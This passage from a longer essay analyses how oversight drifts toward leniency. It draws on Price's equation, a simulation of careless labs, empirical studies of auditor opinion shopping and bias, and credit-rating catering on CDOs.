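No auditor has changed, so every Δz is zero and so is the within-overseer term. Selection accounts for the whole rise of 2.5 percentage points.

Average leniency would rise by the same amount if no client moved and one strict auditor in twenty became lenient. The selection term would then be zero and the within-overseer term 0.025. An investor who saw only the average couldn't tell these two markets apart.

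The equation also covers the better of two ratings, if the population consists of ratings rather than raters. Publishing only the higher rating doubles its weight and reduces the other's to zero, so the selection term is half the gap between them. On average, this term is the same 0.56σ.

This lets us define selection-only capture exactly. It occurs when the judgments that people rely on have come to favour the overseen party consistently, the selection term accounts for the whole shift, and Δz is zero for every overseer. The last condition is needed because the within-overseer term could also be zero overall if some auditors became more lenient while others became stricter. Whether a change counts as selection also depends on what counts as an overseer. If an audit firm promotes its easygoing partners and loses its strict ones, the firm's standards change even though no partner's do. Since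 the partners make the judgments, it seems best to count them as the overseers and treat this as selection.

The drug case is harder to classify because some researchers without industry funding also began using the quicker measure. If they switched from a stricter measure because the quicker one had become normal in their field, their part of the shift belongs in the within-overseer term.

Price's equation is an accounting identity, true of any set of numbers by definition, so it can't show that leniency causes lenient auditors to grow. Gardner recounts that critics have compared it to a footballer's plan to win "by scoring more goals than the other team". He replies that someone just learning the game needs to know exactly that. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, shows that the equation's split is just the rule for finding the change in a product. The split has a causal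 meaning only when a researcher specifies what would have happened otherwise.

Suppose the lenient auditors in the illustration also charge less, and clients stay with them only because of the price. The selection term is still 0.025. To show that clients stay because of the leniency, a researcher would need evidence of how many would have stayed with the same auditors at the same price if the audits had been strict. Investors are equally exposed either way, but a regulator who wants to fix the problem needs to know the cause, since a rule against rewarding leniency won't do much if clients are choosing on price.

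### Selection that nobody aims at leniency

Issuers who hide a low rating know what they are doing, and so did the drug companies, at least in part. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models a case where nobody wants bad judgments, using scientific laboratories that judge whether hypotheses are true. A lab that accepts hypotheses too readily is lenient in much the same way as an auditor who approves accounts too readily.

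The simulation has 100 labs, all of them honest. One new hypothesis in ten is true. Labs can publish positive results, but they can publish negative ones only when repeating earlier work. Each lab puts some level of effort, from 1 to 100, into avoiding false positives, and labs that put in more effort run fewer studies.

Suppose two labs each detect 80% of true hypotheses. The careful lab, with an effort of 75, wrongly supports 5% of false hypotheses and begins a study in 62.5% of periods. The careless lab, with an effort of 15, wrongly supports 20% and begins a study in 76.5% of periods. Over a hundred periods, the careful lab will publish about 8 new findings, of which 36% are false, and the careless lab about 20, of which 69% are false. The careless lab publishes more partly because it works faster, but mostly because a larger share of its studies give positive results.

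At every step of Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, an old lab closes and a lab with a strong record founds a new one, which inherits the founder's methods with small random changes. When they let effort vary in this way, it fell from 75 almost to the bottom of the scale, where about 88% of the positive results on new hypotheses are false. No lab in the simulation decides to be careless. Universities that hire people with long publication lists would produce this result even if they wanted good science.

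The simulation shows that such a process could work, but not that it has happened. For empirical evidence, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of published research from 1960 to 2011, mostly in the social and behavioural sciences. On average, the studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this didn't improve over five decades despite repeated complaints from statisticians. Selection would produce this pattern, but so would scientists knowingly cutting corners to advance their careers. Smaldino and McElreath expect that both happen.

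Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description and found a programming error in the original. In the corrected model, labs mostly repeated earlier studies for a brief period, because replications were easy to publish, but effort still collapsed.

### What selection needs

Price showed that the selection covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of growth on the trait. Here the trait is leniency, and the slope is how much faster an overseer grows for each extra unit of it. In the auditor example, the variance is 0.25 and the slope is 0.10, so the covariance is again 0.025. If either the variance or the slope is zero, selection has no effect.

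Selection can make oversight more lenient only if overseers differ. In a simulation by Holman and Bruner, a company funds scientists whose methods favour its product, and this has no effect if all the scientists use equally favourable methods. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, found that the more varied the scientists' methods were, the more easily a company could move the whole field to the wrong conclusion, even though philosophers of science usually recommend variety as a protection against bias. Making every auditor apply identical standards would remove the variation, but they would then share any mistakes in those standards.

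The differences between auditors also have to last. If an auditor's strictness varies at random from year to year, a company gains nothing by keeping one who was lenient last year. Selection can still work on individual verdicts, as it does in ratings shopping, but the company has to shop again each time.

Retention must depend on the verdicts or on something correlated with them, such as how unpleasant an audit is. The client doesn't have to know in advance which auditors are lenient. In Holman and Bruner's model, the company knows each scientist's bias from the start, which Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto considered unrealistic. In their version, the company learns by funding scientists and seeing what they find, and it still misleads the field. A company that keeps the auditors it gets on with and leaves the others learns in a similar way. Adding a second funder that chose scientists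 at random seemed to counteract the bias effectively, because its funding didn't depend on what they found.

Finally, the penalties for error have to be weak. In the auditor illustration, if lenient auditors lost a further 5% of their clients each year because of scandals, the lenient share would settle at 60% instead of 75%. Their advantage would disappear only if they lost a further 10% a year. Penalties on that scale seem unlikely when a company's collapse soon after a clean report doesn't count as proof of a bad audit.

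Even a severe penalty can fail to prevent carelessness if some careless labs escape it. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, a lab lost 100 times as much from a failed replication as it had gained from the original publication. When half of all studies were replications, effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum. In a simpler comparison without evolution, enough replication could leave careful labs better off on average. But some careless labs escaped detection by luck, and they had the longest publication lists. When only the most successful labs pass on their methods, the average lab's penalty makes little difference.

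## What the evidence on auditor switching shows

If companies change auditors to get better opinions, the new auditor's first opinion should tend to be better than the old auditor's last one. Chow and Rice (1982), Krishnan (1994), and Krishnan and Stephens (1995) looked for this improvement and didn't find it. Choi, Chung and colleagues (2014) review this work in *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee*. They report that companies often changed auditors after a bad opinion but did no better with the new one. Companies seemed either not to be shopping for opinions or to be doing so without success.

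But last year's opinion may be the wrong comparison. Suppose Birch received a clean opinion last year, has since lost its main customer, and expects a going-concern opinion from the same auditor this year. It hires another firm, which gives it a clean opinion. The early studies would have recorded no improvement, because Birch's opinion was clean both before and after the switch, even though switching spared it a warning.

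### The opinion a company would have received

Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, changed the comparison. He asked what opinion each company would have received this year if it had made the opposite choice, keeping an auditor it had dismissed or dismissing one it had kept. Nobody can observe that opinion, so he estimated it. Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, applied the same method to American companies and sets it out in three steps:

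1. Estimate how the chance of a modified opinion depends on a company's finances, its opinion last year and whether its auditor is new. The model lets these factors matter more or less under a new auditor than under an old one.
2. Use the model to calculate two probabilities for every company: the chance of a modified opinion if it keeps its auditor (P_keep) and the chance if it switches (P_switch).
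3. Test whether companies are more likely to dismiss their auditor when P_keep − P_switch is larger, after allowing for other known reasons for dismissals, such as size and financial trouble.

If Birch's modeled chance of a modified opinion is 30% with its present auditor and 12% with a new one, switching counts as shopping. If the figures are reversed, staying counts as shopping, because the present auditor is the more lenient choice. The companies that stayed provide the evidence of what the old auditors would have done. When Lennox left them out of his British data, he got the same negative result as the early studies.

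Including them reversed the result. According to Choi and colleagues' summary, UK companies between 1988 and 1994 would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite choice about switching auditors.

The American data, from 1996 to 1998, cover 828 dismissals and 18,445 cases in which a company kept its auditor. New auditors were less likely than old ones to repeat a modified opinion, but somewhat more likely to modify one that had been clean. Switching therefore tended to help a company only if its last opinion had been modified. Lennox classed 142 of the dismissals, or 17%, as shopping, and in those cases the switch lowered the predicted chance of a modified opinion by 18 percentage points on average. In the other 686 it raised the chance by 1.7 points. Averaged over all 828, switching lowered the chance by less than two points, which is why studies that lumped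 every switch together found no improvement.

The figure of 142 is weak evidence of motive, because Lennox counts a dismissal as shopping whenever the model predicts a better opinion from a new auditor. The count would include a company that switched to save on fees and happened to gain a better opinion. The evidence of purpose comes from the third step, where companies dismissed their auditors more often when they stood to gain more.

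That evidence rests on strong assumptions. Managers' expectations have to resemble the model's predictions. The model also predicts the behaviour of a typical new auditor, while managers may have had a particular one in mind. Most importantly, companies that switch have to resemble companies that stay in every relevant way the model doesn't measure. If the managers of switching companies tend to know that a large order is coming, a new auditor may give a clean opinion because of the order, and this will look like leniency in the model. Lennox checked whether other motives were distorting his result by removing the 163 companies that had disclosed a reason for the dismissal, most often lower fees. The result barely changed, though most companies had disclosed no reason.

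He also found some behaviour that is hard to put down to fees. The dismissals he classed as shopping came 49 days before the end of the financial year on average, compared with 105 days for the rest. Companies may have waited until they were fairly sure of a bad opinion, wanted the new auditor to have less time, or needed longer to find a compliant one. (A finance director who had simply lost patience after an autumn of arguments would also leave late.)

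Audit committees approved 38% of the shopping dismissals and 65% of the others. Lennox concluded that the committees that didn't approve a dismissal had disapproved of it, rather than never discussed it, because they met about as often as the others. Independent members were then more likely to leave the committees that had disapproved. The filings don't show whether they resigned or the managers pushed them out. Either way, the company lost the people most likely to object next time, so selection may have acted on the auditor's overseers as well as on the auditor. These dismissals took place before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave audit committees direct responsibility for hiring auditors.

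### Companies that failed without a warning

When a company switches auditors and gets a more favorable opinion, the new opinion may be accurate, because the old auditor may have been too strict. In that case, the switch doesn't harm investors. To find out whether auditor shopping misleads anyone, researchers need to know how the companies fared afterwards.

Chung, Sonu and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion shopping to avoid going concern audit opinion and subsequent audit quality*, applied Lennox's method to distressed American companies, meaning those with a loss or negative cash flow from operations. According to the American Accounting Association, the study covered 11,628 company-years from about 3,560 companies. In 57% of those company-years, the company made the choice that the model predicted would get it a better opinion. Of these shoppers, 16% received a going-concern opinion, against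 28% of the rest. Among 142 companies that filed for bankruptcy, 45% of the shoppers had received a clean opinion beforehand, compared with 19% of the non-shoppers.

A company that decided by tossing a coin would make the favourable choice half the time, so the 57% is not the share of troubled companies that set out to find a lenient auditor. The bankruptcy figures matter whatever the companies intended, because their investors needed a warning, and investors in the shoppers were much less likely to get one.

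Chung and colleagues found more missed failures and more restatements, which are later corrections of published accounts, among companies that switched auditors. Companies that shopped by keeping their existing auditor showed little of either. This counts against the idea that shopping consists only of ending up with a lenient auditor, because a lenient auditor should do as much harm to an old client as to a new one. The researchers' explanation is that a new auditor has not yet recovered the cost of taking on the client, and so has more to lose by upsetting it. If so, switching affects how the auditor behaves as well as which auditor the company gets.

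Part of the gap may have a more mundane explanation. Switching is expensive and disruptive, so a company that switches probably expects to gain a good deal. Most companies stay with their auditor anyway, and under the model this counts as shopping even if the predicted advantage is tiny. Many of the "shoppers" who stayed may never have considered switching, and their auditors may have been no more lenient than average.

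There is also some evidence that the auditors were lenient in general, not just with particular clients. Audit firms that took on many companies that had switched auditors to shop for leniency did poorer work for their other clients too. The creation of the PCAOB in 2003 seems to have discouraged shopping only briefly. Shopping fell sharply between 2004 and 2006, then returned to its earlier level.

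### A different view or impaired independence

In an earlier working paper, Choi and the same three colleagues distinguished two reasons for switching auditors. A company seeking a different view believes its auditor is too strict and looks for one who sincerely reads the situation differently. A company seeking impaired independence wants an auditor who will give in to pressure. Either may get a clean opinion, but the researchers expected consistently worse audits only where independence was impaired. They also expected higher fees in those cases, since an auditor has little reason to compromise without extra pay.

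They tested this on 30,333 American company-years, including 2,524 changes of auditor. Companies that switched when the model predicted a better opinion had more restatements afterwards and larger discretionary accruals, and they paid their new auditors more. (Accruals are the part of profit that hasn't yet arrived as cash, and the discretionary part is what a statistical model can't explain from the company's ordinary business.) The researchers concluded that the auditors' independence had suffered.

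That conclusion leaves out Carver, which is lenient without being under anyone's influence. A company that switched to Carver would have worse accounts afterward, just as if it had switched to an auditor it could bully. Worse accounts are therefore evidence against the harmless explanation, that the new auditor has a different view and is at least as accurate as the old one, but they don't show that the new auditor gave in. The higher fees are better evidence of that. But an honest auditor might charge more for a risky client, and the published article's abstract reports the missed failures and restatements but not the fees.

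Some companies seem to switch for a more accurate view. In the working paper *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2017, revised 2019), Chen, Francis and Hou studied American companies that moved between offices of the same audit firm. By Lennox's test, these companies were shopping, and they succeeded in avoiding going-concern opinions. But the successful ones were more often at low risk of bankruptcy, tended to choose offices that gave few false alarms, and later had higher-quality earnings than companies whose shopping failed. According to *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?*, an article from the Smith School of Business, the companies were also more likely to move to larger offices with relevant expertise. So Lennox's test can detect that companies choose auditors with the opinion in mind, but not whether that opinion is wrong.

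A stronger objection comes from a mathematical model that Lu published in 2006, as described by Choi and colleagues. In the model, neither shopping nor the threat of it impairs the independence of the old auditor or the new one, and the new auditor does better work than the old. The restatements and missed bankruptcies count against the claim that the new auditor does better work, at least for American companies that switched outright. The claim about independence is harder to refute, because an auditor can be fully independent and still too lenient.

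Evidence from individual auditors comes closer to Carver's case. *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2016) studied companies in China that kept the same audit firm but influenced its decision to replace the partner in charge of their audit, so the comparison is between partners rather than firms. When a company's opinion improved after such a change, the incoming partner had a stronger record of giving clean opinions than the outgoing one. Selection would produce this pattern, though the record alone can't show whether a partner is honestly lenient or gives in to every client.

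Commercial pressure also contributed to successful shopping. The same study found that shopping was more likely to succeed when the client was economically important to the audit firm, and less likely when the firm was a partnership rather than a corporation. The companies that succeeded had lower-quality earnings. This pattern may not hold everywhere. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found successful shopping between audit firms in Spain, but none between partners.

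### Profits that rise after a switch

A company can look for an auditor who will accept more flattering accounts, instead of shopping for the opinion itself. Those accounts then earn a clean opinion. Accounting estimates are a convenient way to do this. For example, if a company decides that its unchanged machines will last fifteen years instead of ten, it spreads their cost over more years and reports a higher profit this year.

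DeFond, Zhang and Zhao studied changes in accounting estimates in *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Compliant Auditors?*, a 2018 working paper. Their sample covered 1,809 auditor switches at 1,528 American companies, and they compared up to three years before each switch with up to three years after it. They used the companies' filings to separate changes in estimates that managers had made at their own discretion from those involving an outside party, such as a tax authority or an independent appraiser.

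| Change in an accounting estimate | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Managers' discretion, raises profit | 82 | 180 |
| Managers' discretion, lowers profit | 88 | 76 |
| Outside party involved, raises profit | 40 | 46 |
| Outside party involved, lowers profit | 29 | 45 |

Companies made discretionary changes that raised profit in 2.00% of company-years before a switch. After allowing for differences in the companies' finances and auditors, the researchers estimated that a switch added 2.49 percentage points, more than doubling the rate. The changes also became larger. Discretionary changes that lowered profit became slightly rarer, whereas a general review of old estimates prompted by the new auditor should have produced changes in both directions.

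The flattering estimates seem to have been a bad sign. Companies that made them after a switch became 6.3 percentage points more likely to restate their profits downwards, against a sample average of 4.8%. Among distressed companies, the chance of a going-concern opinion fell by an extra 15 percentage points for those that made such estimates after a switch. Early studies had looked for better opinions among all companies that switched, but DeFond and his co-authors found them in the small group that also raised its profits.

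The published version, *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Auditors Who Allow Them to Opportunistically Report Positive News?* (2025), concentrates on dismissals and counts every change in estimates that raises profit, so the figures of 2.00% and 2.49 points come only from the working paper. Its main finding is still that such changes became more frequent and larger after a dismissal, while changes that lowered profit showed no similar pattern. The companies making the profit-raising changes were also more likely to restate their earnings, to hit their earnings targets and to receive letters from the SEC questioning their estimates. An intermediate version, *Do Managers Successfully Shop for Lenient Auditors?*, reports that discretionary changes drove the results.

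In the working paper, the researchers also measured how lenient each audit office was with its other clients in the year before a company switched. They compared how often those clients raised profits through estimates with how often their finances would predict. The new offices' clients did so 0.5 points more often than predicted, and the old offices' clients 1.5 points less often. On average, companies therefore moved to auditors who were already more permissive, which did not require any auditor to relax its standards.

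DeFond and colleagues say they can't tell whether the new auditor knew the estimates were doubtful. It may have known and accepted them anyway, or managers may have been able to fool it because it didn't yet understand the business. It may also, like Carver, have fully understood the estimates and thought them reasonable.

### When the law makes the choice

All these companies were free to keep or dismiss their auditors, which makes it difficult to separate the effects of having a lenient auditor from the effects of wanting one. South Korean law took away much of that freedom for a time. A rule that took full effect in 2000 required companies on the main stock exchange to keep the same auditor for three years, and it covered companies on the second exchange from 2002. From 2006, companies also had to replace any auditor they had used for six years. Legislators voted in 2009 to abolish this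 forced rotation.

*To Hide Behind the Mask of Mandates* (2025) uses these rules to look for what its author calls disguised opinion shopping. The author first used companies free to choose whether to switch auditors to estimate a company's chance of getting a modified opinion from its old auditor and from a new one. The author then applied these estimates to companies under a mandate, predicting that each would prefer the option with the lower chance. A company counts as a disguised shopper if the law happened to require the option it was predicted to prefer. That was true in 58% of 6,962 company-years under forced retention and 36% of 494 under forced rotation.

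Under forced retention, companies that got their predicted preference had about a fifth lower odds of a modified opinion than the others, after adjusting for their finances and last year's opinion. They also had higher discretionary accruals and more irregular figures, judged by how far the digits departed from the usual pattern in financial data. Once they were free to choose again, they were much less likely to change auditors. Under forced rotation, companies that got their predicted preference did not differ from the rest on any of these measures.

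The author thinks forced retention protects a cosy relationship, since the auditor can't lose the client for three years and hopes to be reappointed afterwards, whereas a new auditor has to learn the business from scratch. This is plausible, but finding no effect under rotation is weak evidence, because with only 494 cases a moderate effect could easily go undetected.

The result for retention is firmer, but it doesn't show that anyone was disguising anything. The study infers each company's preference from its finances and past opinions and has no direct evidence of what managers wanted. Companies also chose their auditors freely in the first year of each three-year term, so a company stuck with a lenient auditor in the third year may have picked it for its leniency. The companies predicted to prefer staying were already more profitable, smaller and younger than the others, and had fewer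 independent directors. The study adjusts for many such differences but can't adjust for all of them. Its definition of a modified opinion is also unusually broad. It covers about 55% of all reports because it includes clean opinions with worrying remarks attached.

The study casts doubt on whether stopping companies from firing their auditors is enough to protect the audit, because a company that already has a lenient auditor loses nothing under such a rule. Lee and colleagues (2024), whose work the study describes, compared whole regimes and found that forced retention reduced opinion shopping and forced rotation increased it. Both findings could be right, since a rule may reduce shopping overall while preserving existing lenient relationships.

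### Whose purpose the evidence reveals

These findings don't require the auditor to take part in a plan, because a company can get what it wants from an auditor who doesn't know why it was hired. The more permissive audit offices in America and the more generous partners in China had records of leniency that didn't depend on the new client. Some of them may well have been giving in to all their clients, which would leave the same record.

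The companies themselves, however, seem to have been seeking better opinions. They tended to dismiss auditors when a switch was predicted to bring a better opinion, and those dismissals came late in the year, often without the audit committee's approval. In the working paper by DeFond and colleagues, flattering estimates were more common after switches in the last quarter and after switches by companies that had reported a disagreement with the old auditor. The published version adds that strong corporate governance limits this kind of shopping, whereas a strong board would have little reason to block a dismissal that merely saved money. Managers who didn't care about the opinion would be unlikely to produce all of these patterns, though each has an innocent explanation.

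Evidence on which auditors keep their clients is more relevant to whether selection needs a purpose. In real markets, as in the invented market of a thousand companies, strict auditors seem to lose clients faster. The Korean study cites Ege and Stuber (2022), who found that audit offices that gave managers more freedom over estimates were more likely to keep their clients. It also cites Cowle and colleagues (2023), who found that client growth was slower at offices that more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' internal controls. In China, *Seek and hide* (2026) found that state-owned companies with lenient auditors were less likely to switch during the anti-corruption campaign that began in 2012.

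Ege and Stuber's result held even for clients that weren't manipulating their earnings. These companies had less to gain from a permissive auditor and may have stayed simply because the audits were easier. They are the closest match in this research to Birch's directors in the innocent version of the story. But they may equally have valued having a permissive auditor in case they needed one later, and records of who stayed and who left don't show which reason applied. The data therefore provide much stronger support for capture without a complicit auditor than for capture that nobody wanted.

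## When auditors themselves change

Carver was lenient before Birch hired it, and its standards never changed, but other auditors' standards might. Suppose Dunn & Co., one of the two strict firms Birch dropped, learns from losing the client and approves similar accounts for its next client. This change in Dunn's own standards belongs in the within-overseer term of Price's equation.

Such a change is called adaptation, and who intends what depends on how it happens. To keep the fee, Dunn may approve accounts it knows are doubtful, in which case it intends to be lenient even if the client never asked it to be. Dunn may instead want its client to be sound and read unclear evidence generously without noticing, in which case neither side need intend a bad audit. The client may also set out to change Dunn's opinion. If it pays a bribe, both sides know what they are doing. If it persuades Dunn with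 arguments it knows are wrong, only the client knows that Dunn is being misled. If the client believes its own arguments, both can be honestly mistaken.

### The threat of dismissal

A client can influence a calculating auditor without a bribe if it can take away income the auditor already counts on. The economist Linda DeAngelo explained in 1981 how this situation arises, and *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) summarises her argument. Auditors have to learn a new client's business, so the first audit costs more than later ones. Suppose it costs $100,000, and each of the next three costs $80,000. Firms competing for the work will bid $85,000 a year. Bidding below the cost of the first audit is known as low-balling. The winner loses $15,000 in the first year and recovers it at $5,000 a year over the next three. If the client leaves after one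 year, the auditor never gets the $15,000 back.

DeAngelo argued that an auditor's other clients pull it the other way. If they discover that it bent the rules for one company, they may leave too, so the profits it expects from them act as a bond for its good behaviour. A large firm has more to lose and should therefore be more independent. Put as a formula, a calculating auditor gives way when

pR > qB

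Here R is the profit the auditor still expects from the client, and p is how much an objection would raise the chance that the client dismisses the auditor. q is the chance that someone discovers the leniency, and B is what the auditor would then lose. If R is $15,000 and p is 50%, objecting costs the auditor $7,500 on average. If B is $200,000, the auditor gains by giving way as long as q is below 3.75%.

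An auditor who gives in to a client's threat of dismissal keeps the client, so if such threats always worked, there would be no resulting dismissals to count. Choi and colleagues make this point, citing Dye's *Informationally Motivated Auditor Replacement* (1991). In Dye's model, a company generally doesn't replace an auditor who knows as much about its finances as it does, provided the accounts can convey that knowledge. Replacement becomes more likely when the company knows more than the auditor and its private information is more favorable than the auditor's findings. Some dismissals may therefore come from companies with good reason to think their auditor is too pessimistic.

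Simunic and Stein had doubts about DeAngelo's account. Nobody had yet shown that audits become much cheaper with practice, and they found the link between a firm's size and its chance of discovering an error "very vague". A firm with a lot to lose has reason to report the problems it finds, but that doesn't make it better at finding them.

There is also evidence that an auditor's concern for its reputation can outweigh the pressure to be lenient with clients who could dismiss it. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found that, among potentially distressed companies, audit offices were more likely to issue going-concern opinions to their larger clients, whose departure would hurt the offices most. The study attributes this to auditors protecting their reputations.

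### Bias that auditors don't notice

In DeAngelo's account, the auditor knows which opinion is accurate and decides whether to give it. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein, Don Moore and other psychologists and economists think auditors often don't know which opinion is accurate. Without accusing anyone of corruption, *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, argues that biased judgment keeps professionals from being purely impartial, and that auditors are especially prone to such bias because their clients choose and pay them.

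Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this first on 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms. The auditors read five short cases that US accounting rules didn't clearly settle. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, and the second group 21%. Years of experience made no difference.

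Eight percentage points is a modest effect, but the auditors had no real client and no fee at stake. They were also on their guard, since they had signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias" and had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. The experiment can't show whether the bias was unconscious, since some of them may have knowingly answered as they thought a company's auditor would.

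Two further experiments addressed this by collecting a private judgment as well as a public one. Each had 112 participants, mostly young adults, in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. They read about a company that was for sale. The agents gave their clients advice that both sides could see, then told only the experimenter what they thought the company was worth. A panel of eight accounting and finance professors had valued it at $14 million, and an agent whose private estimate came within $3 million of that earned an extra $3.

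| Average private estimate | Seller's agents | Buyer's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment, with three pay schemes | $17.6 million | $9.8 million |
| Third experiment, with a fixed fee | $16.5 million | $11.3 million |

The agents realised that their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. In the second experiment, both groups thought their role had moved their estimates by less than $1 million on average. In the third, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, and only 25% were.

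In the second experiment, some agents received a fixed fee, some were paid according to the sale price, and some hoped that their client would reward them with more business. These schemes did not significantly affect the agents' private estimates, and even agents on a fixed fee favoured their side, but the schemes did affect the public advice. Agents hoping for more business endorsed their client's valuation unchanged only 17% of the time, compared with about half the time for the other agents, and most of the changes they suggested favoured the client even more. These agents may therefore have been trying to please their clients with their public advice, even though the bias in their private estimates was sincere.

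The third experiment varied how well the agents knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them, and some chatted with them for a few minutes first. This made no significant difference either, but each experiment had only 56 agents and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Paying for accuracy didn't remove the bias. It may have reduced it, but every agent was offered the $3, so there was no unpaid group for comparison. In an earlier simulation, a reward for accuracy didn't remove the bias either. Students playing the seller's auditors valued a company 30% higher than other groups did, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives.

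These results may not carry over to professional auditors. The agents had just argued publicly for one side, which isn't an auditor's job, and may have wanted their private figures to match what they had said. Moore and colleagues reply that working professionals would feel this pressure even more. The participants also risked no punishment, whereas King (2002) and Antle and colleagues (2006), among others, have argued that lawsuits and other outside scrutiny give real auditors enough reason to be accurate. Moore and colleagues doubt that the opposing incentives balance exactly, since a client's displeasure is immediate and a lawsuit is distant and unlikely. That is a fair reason to expect some bias, but the bias may not always favor the client. The going-concern opinions given to larger clients suggest that caution sometimes outweighs the wish to please them.

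In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Loewenstein urged the SEC to eliminate conflicts of interest instead of pursuing better training or stronger sanctions. If bias is unconscious, punishing people for it will do less than punishing them for deliberate fraud. But results from a $3 reward are weak evidence of how people would respond to the prospect of losing a career.

### Shopping or catering

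In the ratings market, researchers can sometimes see an overseer depart from its own standards, because rating agencies use published methods and formal models. Skreta and Veldkamp showed that issuers could produce inflated ratings by shopping among honest agencies. Another explanation for inflated ratings is catering, in which an agency loosens a rating to win or keep business. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, tried to distinguish shopping from catering in collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). CDOs pool many debts and sell claims on them in slices, and the safest slices receive the top rating, AAA.

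Bankers did press rating agencies to cater to them. Eric Kolchinsky, a former manager at the rating agency Moody's, told the official US inquiry into the crisis that he had been able to refuse only one deal, a particularly questionable one. The banker went to another agency and got the AAA ratings he wanted. Another former manager, Gary Witt, said that bankers were quite willing to threaten to drop an agency. Moody's and its main rival, S&P, didn't discuss their ratings with each other, but a banker could selectively tell one what the other was thinking.

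Griffin and colleagues first compared 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. If agencies were honest and issuers shopped, a CDO rated AAA by both agencies should have been safer than one with a single rating, because the issuer of the latter might have tried and failed to get a second. Investors seem to have believed this, since they accepted slightly lower interest on CDOs with two ratings, but those CDOs defaulted more often.

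This comparison isn't decisive. Only about 11% of the CDOs had a rating from just one of the two agencies, and Benmelech and Dlugosz's *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) found the opposite, that securities with one rating were more likely to be downgraded. Griffin and colleagues point out that the earlier study looked at the securities inside CDOs and used data ending in January 2008, before many of the downgrades. The pattern also seems to have changed after the crisis. A student thesis that repeated the analysis on newer CDOs (Owlett, 2016) found fewer downgrades among those with two ratings.

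The better evidence comes from 716 CDOs for which Griffin and colleagues had both agencies' assumptions. The agencies' estimates of how likely the underlying debts were to default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how correlated those defaults would be differed by 57%. But in the larger sample, when either agency rated a slice AAA, the other nearly always did too.

The agencies reached the same ratings by departing from their models. If S&P's model allowed 70% of a CDO to be rated AAA and S&P rated 80% of it AAA, that was an upward adjustment of ten points. When Moody's model allowed ten points more than S&P's, S&P added about seven points. When S&P's model allowed ten points more, Moody's added about 3.5. If issuers had only shopped for ratings, and the agencies had never catered to them, the agencies would have had no reason to adjust towards each other's models.

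S&P might have had good information that its own model left out and Moody's model happened to capture. S&P also tended to adjust towards Moody's when its own model was more generous, which a fear of losing business wouldn't explain. Griffin and colleagues suggest that bankers often designed CDOs to fit Moody's model, which would produce this pattern without any catering.

They therefore looked at later downgrades. Adjustments based on good information shouldn't predict downgrades, but these did. An adjustment one standard deviation larger raised the odds of a more severe downgrade by 93% at S&P in the basic comparison, and by 32% to 42% at Moody's. Where S&P had originally judged the debts riskier than Moody's did, it also tended to downgrade the CDO further. Griffin and colleagues can't rule out every other explanation, but the agencies seem to have returned to their original views after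 the sale.

That looks more like calculation than unconscious bias, because an agency knows what rating its own model produces. Still, an analyst who hears that a respected rival is satisfied could sincerely decide that the model is too harsh. The banker would then have persuaded the analyst, and the rating would be the same as if the agency had calculated.

### Moving the auditor to another client

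One way to tell the mechanisms apart is to move a lenient auditor to a client that has no power over whether it stays. A regulator could pick the new client by lottery, pay the auditor from a common fund and fix the length of the job in advance. Suppose that several auditors each approve 40% of bad accounts, while a strict auditor would approve 20%. After the move, they should behave differently:

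| Why the auditor was lenient | Bad accounts approved at first | Bad accounts approved a few years later |
|---|---|---|
| It always was, and clients kept it for that | 40% | 40% |
| It calculated that leniency would keep the client | 20% | 20% |
| It was unconsciously biased towards its client | Perhaps 35% | Perhaps 25% |
| The old client bribed it | 20% | 20% |
| The old client persuaded it | 20% if the argument concerned only that client, 40% if it changed the auditor's general view | The same |

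The prediction for unconscious bias is the least certain. In the experiment with professional auditors, those who imagined working for an investor were stricter straight away, so part of the bias may disappear with the role. The agents in the other two experiments couldn't put their role aside when they valued the same company again minutes later. Neither result shows how long a habit of reading evidence generously would last after an auditor moved to a new client.

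A researcher could learn more by also asking the auditor for a private judgment before the move and rewarding accuracy. A calculating auditor knows that the accounts are bad, so its private answer should be strict while its public opinion is still lenient. A biased auditor would give much the same answer in private as in public. Other auditors would also have to examine the new client's accounts, in case those accounts were better or worse than the old client's.

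Real reassignments are rarely this tidy. South Korean regulators have sometimes chosen auditors for particular companies, without measurably improving the audits. That could be because leniency is a lasting trait, or because the threat of dismissal never mattered much. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat came closer to the ideal, though it changed several of their incentives at once. Griffin and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the group rating new deals at the rating agency S&P used more favourable assumptions than the group monitoring them after the sale. The monitors had no deal to win, so the difference would fit calculation, but the groups were also made up of different people, who may have differed in leniency anyway.

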